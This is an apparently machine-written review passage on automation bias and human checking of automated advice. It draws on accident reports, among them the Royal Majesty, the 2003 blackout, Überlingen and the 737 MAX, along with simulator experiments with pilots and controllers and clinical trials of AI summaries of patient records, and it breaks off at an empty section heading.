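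The chief officer testified that he did compare them, at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day, and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered that night. At half a mile an hour, the gap would have grown to more than 14 miles by 6 p.m.

The master checked on the ship's progress. He repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge, asked about the buoys that mark the route, and looked at the positions on the chart and the map on the radar screen. The chart positions and the radar map both came from the GPS receiver, so they always agreed. The chief officer took an object on radar for the first buoy because it appeared when and where the GPS had led him to expect one. Glare on the water kept him from seeing the object itself. The second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, because the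 GPS showed the ship on track.

The best evidence that the ship was off course came from the lookouts, who reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. Radio towers with flashing red lights stand at the eastern end of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes, and normally can't be seen from there. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He could have taken the helm at any moment, but did so only when the ship veered, about five minutes before it grounded.

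The NTSB blamed over-reliance on automation, poor training, faulty design and the second officer's inaction. It also criticised the data link, and explained in another letter that the receiver should have sent its mode to the autopilot (NTSB, 1997). An alarm that sounded whenever the two position systems disagreed would have been better still. The autopilot already received both positions, and the alarm would have kept sounding for every new watch, whereas the receiver chirped only once, for one second.

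### The 2003 blackout

A power failure that began in Ohio on 14 August 2003 spread across eight US states and into Canada, and affected about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy used an alarm program with visible and audible signals to alert its operators to events on their part of the grid. IT World Canada, citing the investigators' interim findings, reported that this program was among the systems that failed. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traced the alarm failure to a flaw in software compiled from about four million lines of code.

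The operators did not know that the software had stopped working. According to EEPower's *DOE report says blackout was FirstEnergy's fault*, overgrown trees short-circuited three of the company's high-capacity lines. The Sammis-Star line then failed, which cut a main route for power into northern Ohio and overloaded lines in neighbouring areas. The operators made an omission error, as defined earlier, because they took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well.

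Silence from an alarm system can be evidence of a fault if operators know how often alarms normally occur. Suppose a control room normally gets six alarms an hour, at random times. Half an hour without one would then happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so an operator would have good reason to test the system. If alarms normally come once an hour, it takes three hours of silence to justify the same suspicion. A machine can detect a failure much faster. If the alarm program sends a signal every minute to show that it is running, a separate device can sound a warning after two missed signals. This is the single change that would have dealt with the silence. The device has to be separate because the same fault may otherwise stop both.

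FirstEnergy's operators had the authority they needed to prevent the blackout. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final report concluded that the company could have done so by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. It had not understood how badly that system was deteriorating. Working alarms would have given the operators a reason to act, but the operators would still have had to deliberately cut off thousands of customers in time.

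NERC, the North American body for grid reliability, objected to this kind of explanation in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looked instead to the decisions of people and organisations, such as letting trees grow too close to power lines. The objection is fair, and trimming the trees might have prevented more than any software improvement. But running an alarm system that could fail unnoticed was also a human decision.

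### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and both carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. A single Swiss controller was responsible for them.

TCAS works without help from the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the rate at which the distance is shrinking to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

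Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their TCAS units have to coordinate. The first unit to select a direction sends it to the other, which then selects the opposite. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address (an identification number unique to each aircraft) reverses its selection. The pilots do not have to talk to each other or to a controller. TCAS has no authority over the aircraft, so the coordination works only if both crews follow its commands.

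At Überlingen, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. At about the same time, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to "descend Flight Level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic", as quoted in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The cockpit recorder picked up one of the Tupolev's crew saying "It says 'climb'" and another replying that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

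Either the TCAS instructions or the controller's might have worked alone. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have stayed level. The danger arose because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

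No one had all the relevant information. TCAS had the other aircraft's altitude and distance but not the controller's instruction. The controller had both aircraft on radar, but his display did not show what TCAS had advised, and the Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio only shortly before the collision. The Tupolev's crew heard both instructions but did not know that the Boeing had been told to descend. Each captain had final authority over his own aircraft, but that did not determine which source he should believe.

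FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators, the BFU, found ambiguities in the international rules on how pilots should react to TCAS, which national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted differently. The investigators also severely criticized Skyguide, the controller's employer.

The BFU's *Investigation Report* (2004) argued that "only one procedure can be permitted": the crew must follow the advisory at once and then tell the controller. Stopping to discuss it could use up the time left to avoid a collision, and TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has since stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing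 so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

Requiring crews to obey the advisory over the controller is the change that would have mattered most. Showing the advisory on the controller's screen would have given him better information and might have stopped him from repeating his instruction to descend. But his first instruction came at about the same moment as the advisory, so he would have had only seconds to see it, understand it and correct himself. The rule doesn't depend on another message arriving in time, but it means a crew will also obey a wrong advisory, with no chance to check it first.

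### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could act without the pilots' approval. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

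In both crashes, one faulty sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, set off MCAS. Every 737 MAX carries two such sensors, so a second source was already on board, as on the Royal Majesty. But Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, a design that the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) calls a breach of engineering principles and of a federal requirement. The Lion Air crew faced a rapid series of malfunctions that they "did not understand or know how to resolve", according to the Indonesian investigators quoted in Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

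MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees in its original design, and Boeing later raised this authority to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian findings in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). MCAS could also activate repeatedly. The increase made the same sensor fault far more dangerous. If pilots could cope with a total of 3 degrees of unwanted movement (an invented figure), a faulty sensor would have to trigger MCAS six times to exceed that at 0.6 degrees a time, but only twice at 2.5 degrees.

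Boeing had assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and the investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong, particularly when MCAS activated repeatedly. They also concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with a backup.

The single change here is to make MCAS compare both sensors before acting, which World of Aviation reports that Boeing's redesign does. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on 1 flight in 100,000. A function that relies on one sensor will then act wrongly on 1 flight in 100,000. If it acts only when both sensors agree, and the faults are independent, that falls to 1 flight in 10 billion. However, the function will sometimes be unavailable when needed, because comparing two sensors that disagree does not show which is right. The faults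 also may not be independent, since the same workshop could miscalibrate both sensors. The Lion Air aircraft had a badly calibrated replacement sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

The reactor core at Three Mile Island would have survived if the operators had been unable to throttle the emergency pumps. On the 737 MAX, limiting how far the MCAS software could move the stabiliser would have made passengers safer. The two accidents give no general reason to favour the person or the machine. However, the emergency pumps were responding to a real loss of pressure, while MCAS was responding to one bad reading, so how much authority is safe depends partly on the quality of the information that the person or machine acts on.

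### What accident reports can establish

An accident report can show that a mechanism is real. In 1995 the crew of the Royal Majesty followed a false position for a whole day while a correct one was displayed on the same bridge. Before then, an engineer might have argued that no trained crew would do this. Reports can also show how faults combine, which is hard to predict. At Überlingen, each part of the plan was reasonable given the information available to the person or system that proposed it.

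Investigators can be less certain about which single change would have prevented an accident, because nobody can rerun it. The Indonesian report on Lion Air has 89 findings and names no single cause, as Bellamy (2019) notes. The misleading light at Three Mile Island is another reason for caution about such choices, since it had looked like a sensible fix for an earlier failure. Investigators also know the outcome. A hot pipe is an obvious clue to anyone who knows that the valve was open, but the operators had often seen that pipe run hot when nothing serious was wrong.

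Accident reports give little indication of how often such failures happen. In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island discussed the case because it was looking for earlier warnings. Many other faults that people catch in time are never investigated.

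Even a complete list of accidents would leave the accident rate uncertain. American nuclear plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by 1979, and one accident in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about once in 70 reactor-years to once in 16,000. To judge how likely an accident like Three Mile Island had been, the commission used a separate engineering study of possible failures. It concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected by then.

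Accident files also leave out the accidents that automation prevents. If TCAS averted twenty collisions and contributed to one, the files would contain only that one. The BFU, which investigated the Überlingen collision, wanted crews to follow TCAS more strictly, but someone who judged the system from that accident alone might want to remove it from aircraft.

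## Simulator experiments with pilots, controllers and plant operators

In a simulator, researchers can give many people the same fault, some with the aid and some without it, and count who notices. This is close to rerunning an accident without the automation, which nobody can do with a real one. The researchers also know how often the aid was right, which is missing from accident files.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. The eight flights lasted a little over an hour in total and included 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent for six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.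 The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught all twelve errors by checking the gauges and map on the same screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
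| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid made about 11 mistakes per 100 events, against 16 for the others, although more than half of those 11 came from failing to catch the aid's errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) nevertheless treated the experiment as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits.

The aid gained each student about 11 correct responses on the events where it was right and lost them about 6 on the twelve where it was wrong. The loss is that large because the totals imply that students without the aid handled nearly all of those twelve events correctly. The aid was therefore worth having only if a mistake on one of the twelve was less than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other events.

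The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to miss more events. Students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the task just as hard, so the aid did not free up much attention for other work.

### Professional pilots

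Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of highly computerised airliners on simulated flights that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This link is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they found it only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

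The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they had expected but that had never appeared, so there is reason to be wary of what operators say about their own checking. False memory might explain why the chief officer's account of comparing two position readings on the Royal Majesty did not fit the ship's actual error.

An aid can also mislead professionals by suggesting a bad plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms using one of three versions of a planning program. In the first, the pilot drew routes on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second also found a route on request, within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

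On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's first suggestion was poor because it led east between two large thunderstorms that could have merged. The program had treated the weather forecast as certain, although summer storms in Texas are hard to predict. On another flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the program suggested the better route, which was to the north, where the winds were favourable.

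| Version of the program | Took the poor route to San Antonio | Missed the better route to Joliet |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws routes | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Computer also finds routes on request | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer also suggests a route at once | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The difference was four of ten pilots in one group compared with one of ten in the other, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The statistical evidence for the benefit on the Joliet flight is stronger, but the benefit was small. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer, whereas the route to San Antonio was a matter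 of safety.

The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative than the totals. They did not blindly accept the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received one worked out more than one type of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who had to draw their own. Several of them produced the safer western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then fell back on the computer's route without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

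So an observer who checked only whether the pilots had considered alternatives would have recorded that they had. A nurse on a ward could make the same mistake as the pilots by finding one objection to keeping the current morphine dose, then accepting the advisor's proposed dose without looking for objections to it.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

Single experiments like these are small and their results conflict, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the designs within each experiment, with manual control lowest. A design ranked higher if the machine did more of the work at a given stage, or if its work extended to a later stage. The stages run from gathering information to carrying out an action. This ranking can't compare a design that does a lot of analysis with one that does a little decision-making,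 but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

They then ranked the designs by their results, treating two designs as tied unless they differed significantly, and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking by degree of automation. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every increase in automation brought a better result, −1 if every increase brought a worse one, and 0 if there was no trend. For example, tau is 0.82 if the most automated of three designs did best and the other two tied.

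| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| How heavy the workload felt | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but hurt once it had failed. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall." Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level of automation below which it brought benefits without drawbacks.

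The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation of information with automation of decisions, where tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation, so they are better prepared to take over. In the ward example, a nurse who reads that the patient's breathing has slowed has to think about the cause before settling on a dose. If the advisor proposes 1 milligram an hour, he can approve it without thinking about the cause. If the advisor then crashes at 3 a.m., he will have to take over without that understanding.

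An advisor can cross that line from information to decisions without gaining any authority, for example by recommending a dose but not controlling the pump. A hospital that considers only what the advisor can do without consent could therefore miss the step that most weakens the nurse's ability to take over.

However, the evidence for that step is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both. The broader loss after breakdowns is also less certain than the published significance level of 0.03 suggests, because that figure comes from a one-sided test for a loss. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. On the other hand, an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as a tie, which would tend to hide the effect.

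The figures also measure how well people did the job by hand after the automation broke down completely, not how well they caught bad advice. If a language model left a kidney result out of a summary, the nurse would see no sign of a failure. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about who can take over than about when a summary can replace a direct check. Skitka's unannounced events come closer to the second question, because the students had no warning that the aid had failed.

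### The dispute over complex workplaces

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. In one of those three, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft and studied how its reliability affected them. This experiment scored zero on every measure in the meta-analysis, meaning that none showed a significant trend with the degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise made no difference to the overall trade-off, but three experiments with experts are too few to settle that.

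Kaber, who had run several of the 18 experiments, later complained that individual studies gave inconsistent results and questioned how useful the concept of levels of automation was to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning went further, doubting that anyone could use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because simple and complex systems are fundamentally different and the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. They would rather study real complex settings and develop design principles from those studies.

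In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model he had helped create, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could answer some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that an average tau can't predict how operators in a particular control room will cope. It measures only the direction and consistency of a trend, not the size of an effect. But their objection doesn't show that the trade-off is absent from complex workplaces. A plant choosing between an advisor that diagnoses and one that also recommends would do best to test both on its own operators. The 2014 result is a reason to include a breakdown in the test.

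### Remedies for following bad advice

Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions even though the correct gauges were on the same screen. Their display already did what one common proposal recommends, which is to show the raw data next to the advice.

Later experiments help to explain why people follow wrong advice. They may never look at the contrary reading, see it and discount it, or look straight at it without taking it in. Putting the reading closer to the advice mainly helps with the first problem, and even then the advice may draw attention away from the reading. One air traffic control simulation examined the controller who works beside the radar controller. More automation shifted that controller's attention from the radar to the decision-support tool, while heavier traffic shifted it back towards the radar.

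Skitka tested several other remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference. The second crew member also had to watch the gauges, but while solving multiplication problems. If two people had checked independently, and each had let 60% of the wrong instructions through, only 36% would have got past both. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which suggests that they missed the same errors or left the checking to each other.

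Training worked better. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, who were also taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error are and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. This was a real improvement, but the group still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions minutes after being warned about that mistake.

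None of these remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This makes sense, because people have no cue to check when an instruction is missing, as they do when they receive a wrong one. The same problem arises when a written summary leaves out a blood result.

Practising with an aid that fails may be more effective than a warning. Experiments on how automation bias develops have found that one failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct results. But none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so they can't show whether it would reduce the trade-off.

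It is plausible that advisors should state their confidence, but these experiments tested this even less. The route to San Antonio was poor because the program ignored uncertainty in the forecast. A note such as "these storms may merge" would have told the pilots about that uncertainty, but Layton and colleagues did not test such a note. Skitka's students received only a general warning that the aid was imperfect, without any indication of which instructions to doubt.

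Another remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the advice. The closest test of this was the version of the flight planner in which pilots drew all their own routes, and its results were mixed. Only one pilot in ten chose the dangerous route to San Antonio, but four in ten chose an inefficient one to Joliet, and three of the pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, another unaided pilot went all the way round the storm and used 24% more fuel than necessary. Pilots who drew a route first and then saw the computer's might get the benefits of both, but Layton and colleagues did not test this.

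### Newer assistants for control rooms

The aids in these experiments were much simpler than a modern AI advisor. Recent work on newer assistants has focused on what operators want from them. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), two people tried a prototype digital assistant for Swedish air traffic control and then joined other experts in a workshop. The study reports opinions and does not measure how often anyone caught a wrong suggestion.

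The opinions are still informative because they distinguish between tasks. The participants thought the assistant could reasonably coordinate a flight with a neighbouring sector. They objected to handing it a conflict between aircraft, because any of the other aircraft might request a new route at any time and the participants could not tell how the assistant would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most situations and handed back only the hard ones, a concern Bainbridge had raised 42 years earlier. The prototype assistant had authority in the sense used here, because it took a default action if the controller did not answer in time.

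The participants then designed a task that they did trust the assistant with. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland may have to wait up to half an hour before it can turn onto a direct route without crossing a restricted area. The assistant would watch for that moment, notify the controller and open the existing tool for detecting conflicts. The controller would then spend about ten seconds on the check that safety depends on, making sure no other aircraft was in the way. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the controllers trusted the familiar tools behind the assistant more than the assistant itself, but acknowledge that the controllers may simply have been more cautious about a safety task.

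In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues set out requirements for an assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines in power grids. Engineers currently look for solutions by hand and test them in a simulation. Every decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a remedy takes 12 minutes to work, the operator has 8 minutes to choose. If a simulation takes 5 minutes, the operator can check one recommendation but not a second. If the assistant gives its advice 4 minutes into that 8-minute window, even an operator who wants to check it won't have time.

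Neither paper measures how well professionals detect wrong advice from a language model, and neither deals with cockpits or nuclear control rooms. Tests of AI agents working alone can measure how often the agent is wrong, but not how often a person would notice its errors.

### What simulators leave out

Failures are far more common in experiments than in real use. The aid in Skitka's experiment made a mistake about once every five and a half minutes. A ward advisor that produced 30 summaries a day and made a serious mistake in 1 out of 10,000 would do so about once every 11 months. Since people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, they would probably catch a smaller share of a reliable advisor's mistakes than they catch in the simulator.

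Researchers could make failures rarer by giving each participant only one, but then ten pilots provide only ten observations. If four of them follow the bad advice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Measuring a miss rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 participants, and few airlines or power companies can spare that many professionals. Giving each person several failures requires fewer participants, but they are on their guard after the first one, so the later failures are less like real ones.

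Other differences could make people perform worse in simulators than at work. Skitka's students took part for course credit, had two five-minute practice runs and could not hurt anyone, while professionals have more training and more at stake. But the students also knew that their instruments were never wrong. Instruments at work can be, so checking them would be a less effective remedy there than it was in the experiment.

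Simulator sessions are also short. Layton's pilots spent three hours on the experiment, about half of it in training. Sessions of that length can't show whether a controller's skill at resolving conflicts fades over several years of letting an assistant do it, as the Swedish controllers feared.

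## Clinical studies of AI summaries and record search

Hospitals have tested language models that summarize patients' records for clinicians. These studies provide more direct evidence than the simulator experiments about whether a summary can replace the record.

### The Scout trial

Scout, a program built at Duke University's health system, searches a patient's electronic record and answers questions about it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinicians ten cases each, or 200 in all, and compared their work with and without Scout.

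A clinician types a request to Scout in ordinary language. A language model plans the search and hands parts of it to smaller programs, such as one that picks out relevant blood results and another that finds passages in notes. If the clinician asks whether a drug changed a patient's blood results, Scout first looks up when the drug was ordered and then fetches the results from around that time. The programs keep the identification number of every item they retrieve, so Scout can cite a source for each statement in its answer. Such a citation is a provenance link, which connects a statement in a summary to the source passage or reading it is based on. For a clinical note, Scout displays the relevant passage on an "evidence card".

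Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a task and chose ten charts of patients they knew. The participants normally did similar tasks but did not know these patients. In the kidney transplant task, for example, they filled in a form with the cause of the patient's kidney disease, the date dialysis began, the date of the latest heart scan and several other items. Each participant did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, and the order of the two sets was randomized. Because everyone worked both ways (a crossover design), differences in speed between people largely cancel out.

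A typical case took 9.67 minutes with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, or 38% less. Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch and knew which tool they were using, so the figures are less reliable than automatic timings would be.

Gao and colleagues told participants to verify Scout's work, either in Scout or in the record, and to stop the stopwatch only when they would be happy for someone to review the report and act on it. The 6.03 minutes include this checking, so the trial compares reading the record with using a summary and then checking it. No group handed in Scout's answers unchecked, so the trial didn't test what would happen if clinicians stopped checking.

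### The non-inferiority test

The physicians who had designed the tasks scored the finished reports from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing who had written each report or with which tool. Gao and colleagues wanted to show that the Scout reports were no worse, so they used a non-inferiority test. They set the largest acceptable loss in advance, at half a point, and tested whether the results ruled out a larger one. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small trial may fail to detect a real difference.

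| Quality | Average difference (Scout minus record alone) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

Scout passed on all three because the lower end of every interval is above −0.5. If the trial had been smaller and the accuracy interval twice as wide, the interval's lower end would have been about −0.6, and Scout would have failed on accuracy even with the same average in its favour.

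On the accuracy scale, a score of 8 means no clinically significant errors and 7 means an error of moderate clinical relevance, so the limit is half of one such step. That is sensible for everyday quality, but an average can hide rare, severe errors. If 1 report in 20 fell from 8 to 0 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.4. The accuracy result is compatible with such a fall in 1 report in 40. A sample of 100 Scout reports is also too small to establish that grave errors are rare, because by the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with a rate of 3%.

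Unlike in many summary studies, the reviewers already knew the patients, so they were well placed to notice missing information. However, only one reviewer scored each specialty's reports.

The forms probably helped too, because someone who has to enter the date of the latest heart scan will notice if Scout hasn't supplied one. A nurse's morning summary usually has no blank for the kidney result, so a missing result is easier to overlook. The trial therefore supports relying on Scout more for a defined list of questions than for an open-ended account of a patient.

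Participants rated their own performance about 5 points out of 100 worse with Scout, although the reviewers did not rate it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding information yourself makes you more familiar with it, and therefore more confident. These clinicians did not trust the tool too much, at least in their first few cases.

### Relying on the summary alone

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a summary without a check. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They had only the record for half the patients, and both the record and an AI summary for the other half. A language model produced each summary by extracting a fixed list of items from earlier notes and then writing them up, with references at the end.

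Physicians who had the summary answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. They scored 86.7% on average, against 88.1% for physicians with only the record, and took 9.45 minutes instead of 10.30. Neither difference was statistically significant. But Verma and colleagues tested only for a difference, and eight physicians are too few to show there is none. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that having the summary could still lower scores by about 5 percentage points, or one extra wrong answer per patient.

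Physicians were right 88.0% of the time when they took their answers from the summary and 86.4% when they took them from the record. They chose which to use for each question, so the two figures are not a direct comparison of the sources. They relied on the summary for 83% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. They may have kept the harder questions for the record, which would be a reasonable way to use a summary. If so, 88.0% is not the accuracy to expect from someone who never opens the record.

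Doctors do not always have time to read the whole record instead of a summary. In Britain, a general practitioner usually has ten minutes per appointment, and Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* that doctors took a median of seven minutes to read and absorb a patient's last ten consultations. For the comparison, seven doctors wrote 70 fictional patient records. GPT-4 and another doctor from the group each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors from the group then rated both summaries.

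The doctors' summaries scored 7.39 out of 10 on average and GPT-4's scored 7.00, although GPT-4's scored higher for 25 of the 70 records. Raters found 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important, but raters agreed that its summaries were free of superfluous information only 41% of the time, compared with 92% for the doctors' summaries.

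The raters, who were also co-authors of the study, were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. Their expectations about AI could easily have shifted the scores by 0.39 points in either direction, so the safest reading is that the two kinds of summary were about equally good.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, measured what human review adds to AI drafts. In February and March 2025, 17 physicians in Kyoto University Hospital's eye department wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Eight were randomly assigned to edit AI drafts and nine to write from scratch. Reviewers scored the physicians' documents and the unedited AI drafts.

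| Average quality out of 10 | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Written by a physician | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The unedited drafts scored lowest and the edited drafts highest, with editing adding 1.8 points to the summaries and 2.7 to the letters. The edited drafts' advantage over physicians' own writing was statistically clear only for the letters. On these results, a hospital should not send out the drafts unread, though the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small one chosen for speed, and a stronger model might well have done better. Reviewers judged the unedited drafts about as safe as the physicians' own documents, despite their lower scores. The trial was a pilot in which a single reviewer scored each case, and the eye department had developed the tool jointly with a company.

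### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The Kyoto physicians saved almost no time by editing drafts. Editing took about 59 seconds less than writing for a discharge summary but about 53 seconds more for a referral letter, and either difference could be due to chance. For a patient who needs both documents, the differences roughly cancel out.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. The software placed a chart of the patient's readings beside each section of text so that the physicians could check it quickly. They changed only about 8% of the content and found no errors that threatened safety, yet Zhang and colleagues concluded that reviewing a report took as long as writing one. They call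 this an "accountability paradox", in which a physician responsible for every line has to check every line, however accurate the draft is.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because nobody reported timing the reviews. Instead, three physicians rated the time saved on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant no change from their usual practice. Their individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38, for an overall average of 4.79, so on average they did not feel faster, and one felt slower.

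The paradox is plausible and may help explain why these studies disagree. The physicians in Verma's study were answering questions in a laboratory, not treating patients, and they skipped the record for most questions. A physician who has to sign the result may not feel free to skip the record.

The time saved also depends on the task. Participants in the Duke trial searched real records with answers scattered across years of notes, so finding a fact took much longer than confirming it. In Kyoto, the records were short and invented, and a physician could write a referral letter by hand in about three minutes, which left little time to save. An AI summary should therefore save the most time when searching is slow and checking is quick. Gao and colleagues expected larger savings on longer jobs, such as filling in registry forms, but none were timed in the trial.

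### Errors that survive editing

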